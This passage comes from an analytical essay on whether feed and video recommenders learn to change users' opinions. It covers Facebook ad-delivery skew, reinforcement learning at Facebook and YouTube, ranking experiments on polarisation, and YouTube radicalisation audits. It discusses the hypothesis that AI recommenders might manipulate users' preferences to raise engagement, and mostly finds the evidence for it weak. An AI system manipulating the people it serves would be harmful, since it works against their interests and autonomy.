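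Engineers at Twitter had also put political labels into the system by hand, apparently for measurement rather than ranking. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, an analysis by New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes code released in 2023 that labelled some authors as Democrats or Republicans, and one as Elon Musk, Twitter's owner. The code sent the resulting statistics to the company's platform for testing new features, which shows that the company measured how posts by each party fared.

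Russell's argument requires a recommender to have information about how a person's clicking would change after a particular post, because a strategy for changing people depends on it. None of these studies looked for that information. An embedding that places someone on the left describes their current position, which helps a recommender serve existing tastes and is enough to explain everything the two French studies found. To detect information about how people would change, a researcher could take embeddings from one month and test whether they predict which users will shift after seeing certain posts, beyond what the users' current positions predict.

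### Advertisements that found a skewed audience

The clearest demonstration that a deployed system acts on information about social groups comes from advertising. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) bought hundreds of advertisements on Facebook. An advertiser chooses an audience and a budget, and Facebook uses an automated auction to select who in that audience sees the advertisement, based partly on its predicted relevance to each user.

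Ali and colleagues ran different advertisements at the same time, with the same target audience and budget, and asked Facebook to maximise clicks on the link. In the most extreme cases, the audience reached by advertisements for lumber industry jobs was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85 per cent female, and the audience for taxi company jobs was 75 per cent Black. Some housing advertisements reached an audience that was over 72 per cent Black, and others reached one that was about 51 per cent Black.

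Facebook reports the gender of an audience but not its race, so Ali and colleagues used voter records from North Carolina, where voters state their race. They uploaded a list in which all the white voters lived in one set of areas and all the Black voters in another. They could then infer the race of the people who saw the advertisement from Facebook's report of where they saw it. They swapped the areas in a second list to separate the effect of race from the effect of place.

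The skew appeared as soon as an advertisement started running, before many people could have reacted to it. To find out why, the team took pictures that would stereotypically appeal to men or to women and made them about 98 per cent transparent. People saw a white square, but Facebook still delivered the advertisements differently depending on the hidden picture. In another test, the team swapped the pictures on a bodybuilding advertisement and a cosmetics advertisement after six and a half hours. The gender balance of the two audiences reversed within an hour, although men and women clicked at much the same rates as before. Facebook's software was evidently classifying the pictures and predicting who would respond.

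Budget alone also changed who saw an advertisement. The same advertisement's audience was over 55 per cent male on a very low budget and under 45 per cent male on a high one. Ali and colleagues were testing an earlier suggestion that women cost more to reach because other advertisers compete for them, and the results fit it. If so, an advertiser with a small budget reaches fewer women because of other advertisers' bids, even if the system doesn't predict how women will respond to that advertisement.

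This is good evidence that optimising for clicks can cause unequal treatment that no advertiser asked for. The experimenters controlled what differed between the advertisements, so their targeting cannot explain the skew. They did not measure who applied for a job or found a home, and they say their results don't show how such advertisements are delivered in general.

However, the study is evidence against Russell's picture of ignorance, because the delivery system produced the skew using information about which people respond to which images. The experiments don't establish whether it used gender and race directly or through correlated traits. Facebook had users' stated gender, and in 2016 it had let advertisers exclude people by "ethnic affinity". The system also didn't have to change anybody. It caused harm by treating people differently according to how they already behaved, which a perfectly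 myopic system can do.

### Reinforcement learning at Facebook and YouTube

X's ranker and Facebook's advertising system show how much can result from predicting a user's next action. Russell's fourth step requires a system that optimises over a longer period. At least one large platform has openly used such a system, though for notifications rather than the feed.

Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018), in *Horizon*, describe how Facebook decided whether to send a user a notification. The older system predicted whether the user would click and whether a "meaningful interaction" would follow. These predictions didn't account for effects that appear long after the decision, or for what the user would have done anyway. Someone who opens the app every morning may well click on a notification, but Facebook gains little by sending it.

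The replacement used deep Q-learning, which works like the table-based method in the simulations section but uses a neural network instead of a table. It estimates Q(send), the total future reward if Facebook sends the notification, and Q(drop), the total if it doesn't. Activity on Facebook counts as reward, and each notification carries a penalty. Facebook sends the notification only if Q(send) exceeds Q(drop) by enough. For the daily visitor, both totals are high and the difference is small. The difference may be large for someone who has been visiting less often.

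In a live comparison, the new system at first performed as well as the old one, then did better as engineers retrained it each day on the results of its own decisions. Gauci and colleagues report significantly more activity and meaningful interactions but don't say how large the gain was. A related system, for people who run Facebook pages, trained on several weeks of data at a time and learned to identify those with a "long term intent to stay active". It improved daily, weekly and monthly measures of activity.

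The learning method was model-free, but Facebook's engineers also built a world model, a neural network that predicted how a user's recorded features would change after each action. They used it to check whether the method suited the task, by testing whether any feature both responded to the system's actions and predicted reward. If none did, the task was a bandit problem, in which looking ahead gains nothing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point about Horizon, that reinforcement learning adds nothing to an ordinary predictive score unless actions change features that predict reward.

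This check tests for almost exactly the path that Carroll and colleagues use to define an incentive to influence people, except that the feature in Facebook's check could be something innocent, such as how many notifications the user had recently received. Passing the check shows that a system can gain by changing a user's state, but not that the state is a preference or that the change is bad for the user.

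*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes how YouTube applied reinforcement learning to the choice of videos. The training method, REINFORCE, makes a recommendation more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it, including later reward. A platform usually has to learn from records that an older recommender produced, so engineers weight those records to correct for the difference between the two recommenders. If the new recommender would show a video 4 per cent of the time and the old one showed it 2 per cent of the time, each recorded showing counts double.

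Over a sequence, these weights multiply. If the new policy is one and a half times as likely as the old one to make each of ten recommendations in a row, the record of that sequence counts about 58 times. A few unusual histories then dominate the estimate, and increasingly so with every step. This is a practical form of the difficulty of assigning credit that Freitas-Groff's argument implied, and it gives engineers a reason to keep the horizon short.

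Recent designs vary in how far they look ahead. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) uses REINFORCE to maximise the total discounted reward over a session. A system trained this way could learn to open with a video that leads to six more that evening, but it would get no credit for making the user more interested in a subject by the following month. The feed that X described in 2026 has a shorter horizon still, since it adds up predictions of immediate actions. Long-horizon learning does therefore exist on large platforms, but the documented cases involve notifications and sessions, which fall far short of a learned plan to change someone's politics over months.

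### Product tests as an outer loop

If most feeds rank posts by their predicted immediate effect, their rankers can't plan to change anyone, which is the natural objection to Russell.

But companies often choose which ranker to keep by a different measure from the one it was trained on. Engineers may train a music recommender to predict the next track and the listener's reaction to it, then launch it because total listening time rose in a live test. Facebook's weekly and monthly figures and the testing platform that CSMaP describes are signs of the same practice. The tests also cover weights, layouts and notification rules, which nobody trains.

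The length of a test affects which version wins. Suppose the current feed brings 30 clicks per user per day. A new version brings 29 in the first week, while users get used to an unfamiliar kind of post, and 31 after that. The current feed wins a one-week test by 210 clicks to 203, but the new version wins a four-week test by 854 to 840. The company has then selected for a change in its users, although neither version was optimised for anything beyond the next click. This selection occurs only if each person stays with one version throughout, since moving people between versions would have much the same effect as Krueger and colleagues' context swapping.

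A test that chooses between two versions of a recommender supplies at most one bit of information, so a thousand tests supply at most a thousand bits. That could be enough to set a hundred weights to about three significant figures, but not to build a separate strategy for each kind of user. Any detailed knowledge of individuals has to come from the predictors inside the versions, as it did in Krueger's simulated news service. Weights set without such knowledge can still do harm on a large scale, since each one applies to every user.

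The reply to the objection therefore shows what is possible, but it is much weaker evidence of what platforms have done. A version that keeps people on the platform longer may have changed what they want, but it may also have recommended better music, loaded faster or sent fewer irritating notifications, and the test scores all of these the same. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to compare the interests and opinions, as well as the activity, of groups that had seen different versions of the feed.

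## Field experiments: what changing a live feed does to people

Several research teams have compared the opinions of people who saw different feeds, mostly without a platform's help. People who use ranked feeds differ from those who use chronological ones to begin with, so comparing the two groups directly would not isolate the feed's effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) surveyed American users of X for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* and found that those already on the chronological feed were older, more often college-educated and more likely to use X for hard news. Assigning feeds at random evens out such differences in large groups, so a later gap in opinion that is too large to be luck must come from the feed.

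Randomly assigning users of a real platform to different feed rankings is the strongest available test of whether ranking changes people. Participants are studied with the contacts, habits and opinions they already have.

### What a small experiment leaves out

Changing the feeds of a few thousand participants can't change what everyone else on a platform writes. Suppose a politician's angry posts get 1,000 likes each and her polite posts get 800. A new ranking, applied to everyone, would change these figures to 500 and 900. If researchers give the new ranking to only 1 per cent of her readers, her angry posts still get 995 likes and her polite ones 801. She has no reason to change her tone, so the participants' feeds still draw on her angry posts. Her polite posts would get more likes than her angry ones only if more than a third of her readers had the new ranking. A small experiment would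 therefore miss the ranking's effect on what people write, even if that effect were larger than the direct effect on readers.

Reordering posts also does little to change who is connected to whom. In a letter to *Science*, Solomon Messing of New York University noted that the systems that recommend friends, pages and groups may polarise this network of connections.

A further problem is that the longest experiment described here lasted six months, while many participants had already used ranked feeds for years. If ranking changed them in their first year, a researcher who switches it off in their tenth year is testing whether the change reverses, not whether it happened.

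### The 2020 election study

Around the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to run experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of consenting users a feed in reverse chronological order from 24 September to 23 December, while others kept the ranked feed. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, one hypothesis was that the chronological feed would reduce polarisation over political issues.

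People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms, so the ranking raised engagement. They also saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Yet Guess and colleagues detected no effect on political knowledge, polarisation (including affective polarisation, or dislike of people who support the opposing party) or other key attitudes.

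A companion experiment, which Princeton SPIA (2023) summarises, removed reshared posts for three months in a study of 23,000 Facebook users. Reshares amplified political news, but removing them had no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions.

However, Facebook's ranking changed partway through the study, which altered the control group's feed. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the ranking, which Guess and colleagues had not reported. Meta intended the changes to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible while claims of voter fraud were spreading after the election.

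Guess and colleagues had reported that the untrustworthy share of content was 40.9 per cent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using a different dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24 per cent after 3 November. As a rough calculation, if the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts, the ranked feed contained 59, and undoing a 24 per cent cut would raise that to about 78. The ordinary ranked feed would then have contained about 22 per cent fewer untrustworthy posts than the chronological one, instead of 41 per cent fewer.

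This correction could be too large, since the changes affected only about the last seven weeks of a thirteen-week study. It could also be too small, because a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of their effect. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently.

Bagchi and colleagues did not measure attitudes, so their criticism applies less directly to the null results. If Facebook's ordinary ranking polarises people and the emergency version did not, comparing the emergency version with a chronological feed would not have detected the harm. But Gauthier and colleagues later also found no effect when they switched off a different platform's ranking, so the emergency changes alone are less likely to explain the result.

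Guess and colleagues had already written that comparing Facebook's ranking with a different alternative might have produced different results. That caveat concerns their choice of alternative feed, whereas Bagchi and colleagues object that the ranking itself changed. According to press coverage reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the editor of *Science*, Holden Thorp, said that no correction was warranted, but the journal published an editorial drawing attention to the concerns. Meta said it had been open with the researchers about its actions at the time, and both Meta and its research partners said the company had no control over the conclusions. *Reply to González-Bailón et al*, a critique of a related paper, objects that none of the collaboration's original publications explicitly mentioned the changes.

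Bagchi and colleagues also cite reporting that some Facebook employees said the company ended the emergency measures to increase growth. If so, managers chose a ranking that showed people more untrustworthy news, and no algorithm had to learn to show it.

### X's ranking switched on and off

Guess and colleagues could only remove ranking from people who already had it. Gauthier and colleagues could test both adding and removing it, because X lets users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, they paid American users to stay on one of the two, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before the experiment and 3,759 the ranked one.

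Switching people from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved their opinions to the right. About 25 per cent of those who were switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who were switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively, and they gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime. On an index of all the questions about policy and current news, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Affective polarisation and party allegiance did not change detectably.

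Switching the ranking off had no such effect. The index differed by 0.02 standard deviations between the groups, and the reported significance level implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. If removing the ranking had reversed the effect of adding it, the difference would have been about −0.12, well outside that interval.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Among participants who shared their account names, 11.7 per cent of those who had the ranking switched on followed at least one of the conservative accounts analysed, compared with 8.0 per cent of the others. The chronological feeds of people newly exposed to the ranking also came to contain 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts. When users switch the ranking off, they still follow the accounts they found through it and keep seeing posts from them.

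This could also explain the null results of 2020, because Facebook's users had made many of their connections under a ranked feed.

Another explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed are unusual. They might, for example, care more about controlling what they see and react more strongly when their feed changes. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on age, education and other characteristics, but they could not rule out differences they had not measured.

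The ranked feed's political balance differed only slightly from the chronological feed's. Conservative posts made up 17.1 per cent of the ranked feed and 14.6 per cent of the chronological one, while liberal posts made up 33.0 and 32.0 per cent. The mix of sources differed far more. News organisations supplied 11 per cent of ranked posts and 27 per cent of chronological ones, while political activists supplied 27 and 22 per cent. Ranked posts had also received nearly five times as many likes on average.

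One would expect these posts to be popular if the system ranks by engagement, but that doesn't show that engagement ranking produced the conservative tilt. Gauthier and colleagues say that the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, who by then was Elon Musk, though they also cite an earlier study in which Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content well before he bought the company. A move to the right is also not a harm in itself.

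### Angry posts and stated preferences

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at the posts that engagement ranking selects. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one. Each person judged both feeds, whereas people in the other experiments used only one.

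The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more animosity towards the opposing party, by 0.24. People said they felt worse about that party after reading the ranked tweets than after reading the chronological ones, by 0.17 standard deviations. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that these reactions to single tweets may not last.

The users also rated each tweet by whether they wanted to see more like it. They rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own tests had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranking. On politics, then, what holds people's attention differs from what they say they want, a gap that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan warned about.

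Ranking posts by what users say they want would not necessarily make a feed less partisan. When Milli and colleagues reordered each user's tweets this way, anger and animosity fell, but mainly because tweets from the opposing party disappeared. Attacks on the opposing party remained about as common. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to reorder, so a platform with more to choose from might do better.

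Twitter's ranking at the time predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on it for two minutes. A system like this can put angry tweets first simply because people react to them immediately.

### Fewer hostile posts, or more

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed how many hostile posts appeared in X's ranked feed to find out whether such posts affect people beyond the moment of reading. Their study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes and Partisan Animosity*, later appeared in *Science*. They wrote a browser extension that intercepted each participant's feed, and a large language model scored the political posts for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity and support for political violence. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of these attitudes.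 Hostile posts made up about a tenth of the average feed.

The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with the feed unchanged for the first three. In one half of the study, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some of the 727 participants, which cut their exposure by 91 per cent. In the other half, it added hostile posts from the participants' own side to the feeds of some of the 529 participants, which raised their exposure by 23 per cent.

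Participants rated their warmth towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Each result is barely statistically significant, and the true effects could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 4 degrees. But the two experiments were separate, and the chance that luck alone would produce results this strong in both, each in the expected direction, is about 3 in 10,000.

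Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of these effects with about three years of the long-term rise in affective polarisation in the United States. The comparison doesn't show how long the effects last. Their final survey came the day after the experiment ended. By then, the effects on anger and sadness, which they had detected with short surveys inside the feed, had disappeared.

Removing hostile posts did not significantly affect how long people spent on X or how often they reposted or liked posts. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. On this evidence, ranking by engagement would promote political posts in general, including hostile ones.

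### Feeds designed to reduce hostility

The Center for Human-Compatible AI, at Russell's university, organised the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which invited researchers to submit better feed rankers. It tested five rankers, three of them chosen through the competition. The experiment had 9,386 participants, including a control group whose feeds were left unchanged. For everyone else, a browser extension changed their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months around the 2024 election. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report the results in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*.

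Two of the rankers reordered posts using software that scores qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one also demoted insults and moral outrage. Another inserted news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics. The remaining two replaced political posts, one with posts that contradict party stereotypes and the other with posts that a language model predicted both the average Republican and the average Democrat would value.

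Together, the five rankers reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own. Only two rankers had a significant effect individually: the one that added news, and the one that both promoted constructive posts and demoted hostile ones. The experiment was too small to show that these two were better than the others.

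Of the five rankers, the one that predicted what both parties would value had the most explicit model of people, but it had no significant effect on polarisation on its own. Russell expects better knowledge of people to make recommenders more harmful. Here engineers used such knowledge to try to reduce harm, without clear success.

Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly under the rankers that added news or challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on wellbeing, news knowledge or support for partisan violence.

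Time on Facebook fell by about 22 seconds a day and time on Reddit by 12, but time on X rose by 19. Changing a ranking that already maximises the time people spend should only reduce that time, so X's ranking evidently didn't maximise it, at least for desktop users. X may not have been trying to maximise it. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the project's plain-language account, the team says it doesn't know why the platforms differed.

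The team expects a larger effect if a platform adopted such rankers for everyone, because the extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and writers had no reason to adapt to it. The point about phones is sound, but writers could also adapt in unwelcome ways, such as by learning to write partisan attacks that the software scores as compassionate.

William Brady and colleagues had more control in an experiment described by Northwestern University (2026). They used Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply their own ranking algorithms, and randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks. The first ranked posts by engagement to imitate the major platforms, the second was chronological, and the third gave less weight to politically extreme users. According to a researcher's summary of the paper, *Redesigning algorithms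 to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, the third feed reduced exposure to hostile, moralising and emotional posts. The summary also says that it gave people a more accurate idea of how others discuss politics, and that they enjoyed the platform no less.

### Comparing the effects

The table gives the main results. Sizes are in standard deviations (SD) unless it states otherwise.

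| Study and change | Sample | Duration | Outcome | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues: ranking off | Facebook and Instagram users | 3 months | Polarisation and other attitudes | None detected |
| Companion study: reshares removed | 23,000 Facebook users | 3 months | Beliefs and opinions | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues: ranking on | 1,206 X users | 7 weeks | Views on policy and news | 0.12 more conservative |
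| Same study: ranking off | 3,759 X users | 7 weeks | Views on policy and news | 0.02, not significant |
| Same study: ranking on or off | Up to 4,965 X users | 7 weeks | Partisanship and affective polarisation | Less than 0.01, not significant |
| Milli and colleagues: ranked against chronological tweets | 806 Twitter users | Immediate reaction | Feeling about the opposing party | 0.17 worse |
| Piccardi and colleagues: fewer hostile posts | 727 X users | 1 week | Warmth to the opposing party | 2.1 degrees warmer |
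| Same study: more hostile posts | 529 X users | 1 week | Warmth to the opposing party | 2.5 degrees colder |
| Stray and colleagues: five new rankers | 9,386 users of three platforms | Up to 6 months | Affective polarisation | 0.027 lower |

The results differ partly because the researchers changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all of one narrow kind of post, whereas making a feed chronological affects many kinds of post at once. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil posts but increased political and untrustworthy ones, and these changes may have had opposing effects on people.

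Some outcomes are also easier to change than others. Most people have felt the same way about the two parties for years but may have no settled view of a new criminal investigation. Gauthier and colleagues found that, within one group, people's opinions on current events shifted but their party loyalties did not.

Some of the studies were also too small to detect the effects that others found. If d is the difference between two equal groups in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between people's answers before and after the experiment, then the number of people needed in each group for d to equal two standard errors is

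n = 8(1 − r²) / d²

For a difference of 0.03, this gives about 8,900 people per group if the earlier answers are no help, and 3,200 if r is 0.8. A referee raised this problem in the published peer reviews of Brady's plan. The plan was for 1,600 participants, enough to detect a difference of 0.10. But a 2021 experiment by Ro'ee Levy with 17,635 people had found effects on affective polarisation of only 0.03 to 0.06. Effects detected in small studies also tend to be overestimated, because only large estimates reach statistical significance. The 0.12 that Gauthier and colleagues found among 1,206 people may be too high for this reason.

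If attitudes follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.03 standard deviations moves about 12 people in every 1,000 across a line near the middle, and a shift of 0.12 moves about 48. Shifts of this size could decide a close election if they affected votes in the same way and applied to enough voters. That would still be far less severe than the collapse of democratic institutions that Russell describes, although none of these experiments could have measured harms that build up over a decade or spread through what politicians write.

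### The missing test of a learned strategy

These experiments support the claim that ranking can change people, but they don't show that any ranker changed people because doing so raised its score. Each experiment compared people who had seen different posts, and a ranker that only predicts the next click could have produced all of the differences. Twitter's ranking amplified anger while predicting only users' immediate responses.

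It is unclear whether users become more valuable to a platform when its feed changes their views. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching on X's ranked feed raised users' engagement by 0.14 standard deviations on an index. But they measured this while those users still had the ranked feed, which may just have been more interesting. To separate the effect of the changed views from that of the feed, they would have had to move both groups to the same feed afterwards and compare their activity. If the people who had become more conservative then clicked more than the others, the change in their views would itself have increased engagement.

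The limited evidence on hostility gives little support to the idea that it benefits platforms. Removing hostile posts did not measurably reduce activity on X in Piccardi's experiment, and Stray's rankers slightly increased the time people spent there. This doesn't refute Russell, because a platform could have changed these users years earlier in ways that benefited it, and a few months of milder posts might not reverse those changes.

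A direct test would vary what the ranker optimises. Researchers would train one ranker to maximise immediate clicks and another to maximise clicks over several months, keep each person on the same ranker, and track their opinions as well as their activity. If Russell is right, then compared with the first ranker, the second would get fewer clicks at first, move people's opinions further, and get more clicks later.

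Bluesky's design would let outsiders attempt this test, but it would be expensive. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's competition announcement, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), put the cost of recruiting and paying enough participants at about $50,000 per ranker, and those rankers did not have to learn a long-term strategy from the participants' behaviour. A ranker that had to learn one would need far more participants. The test therefore probably requires a platform to cooperate and to commit to disclosing any changes to its ranking during the experiment.

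## Audits and usage records: how much the algorithm adds to what users seek

Researchers can study a recommender without the platform's help. Most of this work concerns YouTube, which critics in the late 2010s accused of drawing viewers step by step into far-right politics. The dispute is over whether the recommender leads people to extreme videos or people go looking for them.

Counting clicks on recommendations can overstate how much the algorithm adds to what users seek. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. A simple count includes this visit in the recommender's effect, but a shopper who already wanted a hat might have searched for one and reached the same page without the recommendation.

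### Three designs and their blind spots

Many audits use automated accounts, known as sock puppets, which follow a fixed rule while a program records what the platform recommends. For example, *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) describes bots that opened YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign and let autoplay choose the next four videos. Researchers control everything these bots do, but real viewers don't accept every suggestion, as the bots did. Bots also have no opinions, so they can't show whether recommendations change what viewers think.

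Audits that use accounts with no viewing history may understate the algorithm's effect, because the recommender has no history to base its recommendations on. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022) criticises two earlier audits for this, in which 5 and 16 per cent of recommendation paths led from moderate channels to extreme ones. It recommends having each test account watch a set of videos first. Even then, the account may lack information that the platform has about real people. In *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking* (2026), the bots therefore read news articles on other websites before collecting YouTube's recommendations.

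Browsing records show what real people chose to watch. They usually omit the recommendations people saw but ignored, and they can't show what the same people would have watched without a recommender.

Counterfactual bots combine audits with usage records. A bot replays part of a real person's viewing history, then follows the recommender's suggestions. Researchers compare what the bot watches from that point with what the person watched next.

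### Movement towards the far right before 2019

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) used 72 million comments on 349 channels to trace how audiences moved. Besides large media outlets, it covered three communities. The "Intellectual Dark Web" discusses subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views. The "Alt-lite" denies being white supremacist but flirts with white supremacist ideas, and the "Alt-right" supports ideas such as a white ethnostate.

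In 2017, about 1.25 million people commented only on the two milder communities. Of those still traceable in 2018, about 12 per cent, or more than 60,000 people, commented on at least one Alt-right video, compared with roughly 5 per cent of those who had commented only on the media channels. About 40 per cent of the people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on the milder communities.

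This is good evidence that people moved, but the supply of alt-right videos was also growing. Alt-right channels had published only a little over a fifth of their videos before 2016, so someone with far-right tastes in 2014 had less to comment on. Some of the people who appear to have moved may have been finding material they would have watched earlier if it had existed.

The evidence on recommendations is much weaker. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019, without logging in, and simulated a viewer who chose among them at random. Starting from an Alt-lite channel, the simulated viewer came across an Alt-right channel within five steps about 4 per cent of the time when following recommended channels, and about 0.05 per cent when following recommended videos. The second figure is probably too high, because the simulation ignored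 recommendations to channels outside the dataset, which made up over three quarters of the total. The team said it could not make bold claims about the algorithm's role because it had no personalised recommendations and none from earlier years.

### Who watched extremist channels in 2020

In 2019, YouTube changed its recommender to reduce the spread of what it called borderline content. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, studied 1,181 Americans between July and December 2020. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded the videos they watched and, unlike most browsing records, the recommendations beside them.

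The study used lists from researchers and monitoring groups to identify "extremist" channels, such as those of white nationalists, and "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. The second category is broad enough to include Joe Rogan's podcast. Fifteen per cent of participants watched an alternative channel at least once, and 6 per cent watched an extremist one. Just 0.6 per cent of participants accounted for 80 per cent of the time spent on extremist channels.

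People who subscribed to at least one channel of the same type accounted for 93 per cent of views of alternative channels and 85 per cent of views of extremist ones. About half the views of each type followed a visit to a page outside YouTube. Many participants had also answered questions about sexism and race in 2018. A statistical model predicted 0.4 minutes of alternative videos a week for someone with the lowest hostile sexism score and 383 minutes for someone with the highest.

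Chen and colleagues then counted "rabbit holes", adding one condition at a time.

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| Moved to a more extreme type of channel | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| Did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| Did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

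The figure in the last row looks negligible partly because it is a share of all YouTube visits, including those to music and comedy. Views of alternative and extremist channels by people who subscribed to no channels of that type made up about 0.3 per cent of all visits, so roughly one in thirty of those views was a rabbit hole, which is still a small share. But 3 per cent of participants had such a view in under six months, which is many people on a platform of YouTube's size, and Chen and colleagues call their figures lower bounds.

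The definition also counts only arrivals. If a recommendation introduces someone to an extremist channel, and they subscribe and watch 500 more of its videos, the table includes one event and the 500 later views count towards the subscribers' total.

### Replaying real histories

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used desktop browsing records from 87,988 Americans, covering October 2021 to December 2022. They selected 125 viewing histories, 32 from centrist viewers and 93 from people who watched a lot of far-right news.

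For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. Of the other three, one took the top suggestion in the sidebar, one took a random suggestion from the sidebar, and one took a random suggestion from the homepage. Including repetitions, the experiment produced 1,304 runs.

On average, the bots that followed the recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person had. The gap was small for centrists and widened with the amount of far-right material in the person's history. For the bot that took the top sidebar suggestion, each extra far-right video among the first 60 added about 0.003 to the gap, on a partisanship scale with a standard deviation of 0.08, so thirty extra videos would add about one standard deviation.

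In a second experiment, bots watched 30 or 120 far-right videos and then switched to a centrist's viewing history. Far-right suggestions disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, whether the bots had first watched 30 far-right videos or 120. They faded more slowly from the homepage, where a few still appeared after 90 videos. Someone who keeps watching far-right videos for months is therefore giving YouTube new viewing data that leads it to keep recommending them.

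Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences and that recommendations, if anything, moderate it. They limit this conclusion to the period after the 2019 changes. They also note that they had no data from phones and compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

The conclusion also depends on the baseline, and the real person's history doesn't show what they would have watched without recommendations, because YouTube was making them throughout. Suppose far-right videos would make up 60 per cent of someone's viewing without recommendations. YouTube fills 20 per cent of their homepage with such videos, and by choosing those the person raises the share to 80 per cent. If a bot chooses at random from the same page, only 20 per cent of its viewing is far-right. The comparison makes the recommender seem to reduce far-right viewing, although it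 has increased the person's. The experiment shows that YouTube didn't push a passive viewer towards the extremes, but it is weaker evidence about a viewer who actively chooses among the recommendations.

### The amplification paradox

By 2022, audits had found that sock-puppet accounts that followed recommendations drifted towards partisan or conspiratorial videos, while the records of real users showed no such drift. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) use a simulation to explain why an algorithm that favours extreme content isn't driving its consumption.

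The 600 users range from far left to far right, and the 600 items fall into five political types. Each item has a utility for each user, meaning how much it appeals to them, and the extreme items appeal strongly to only a few people. The recommender uses collaborative filtering: it finds the ten users whose records are most like a given user's and suggests what they watched. It has no information about politics beyond this table of who watched what, and it has no long-term objective.

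When a new user started with one far-right item and then chose at random among the suggestions, the far-right share of suggestions rose from about 13 per cent to 17 per cent in 20 steps. Far-right items made up 12.5 per cent of the catalogue, so the starting share was close to chance. A likely reason for the rise is that fans of a small category have mostly watched the same few items, so a few random clicks on those items can make an account closely resemble theirs.

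When users instead chose items with probability proportional to their utility, the drift disappeared. Suppose 3 of 20 suggestions are far-right and 17 are centrist, and that for a centrist user a far-right item has a tenth of the utility of a centrist one. A bot choosing at random picks a far-right item 15 per cent of the time, but the user picks one only 1.7 per cent of the time (0.3 / 17.3). The recommender records the user's choice and is then less likely to suggest far-right items.

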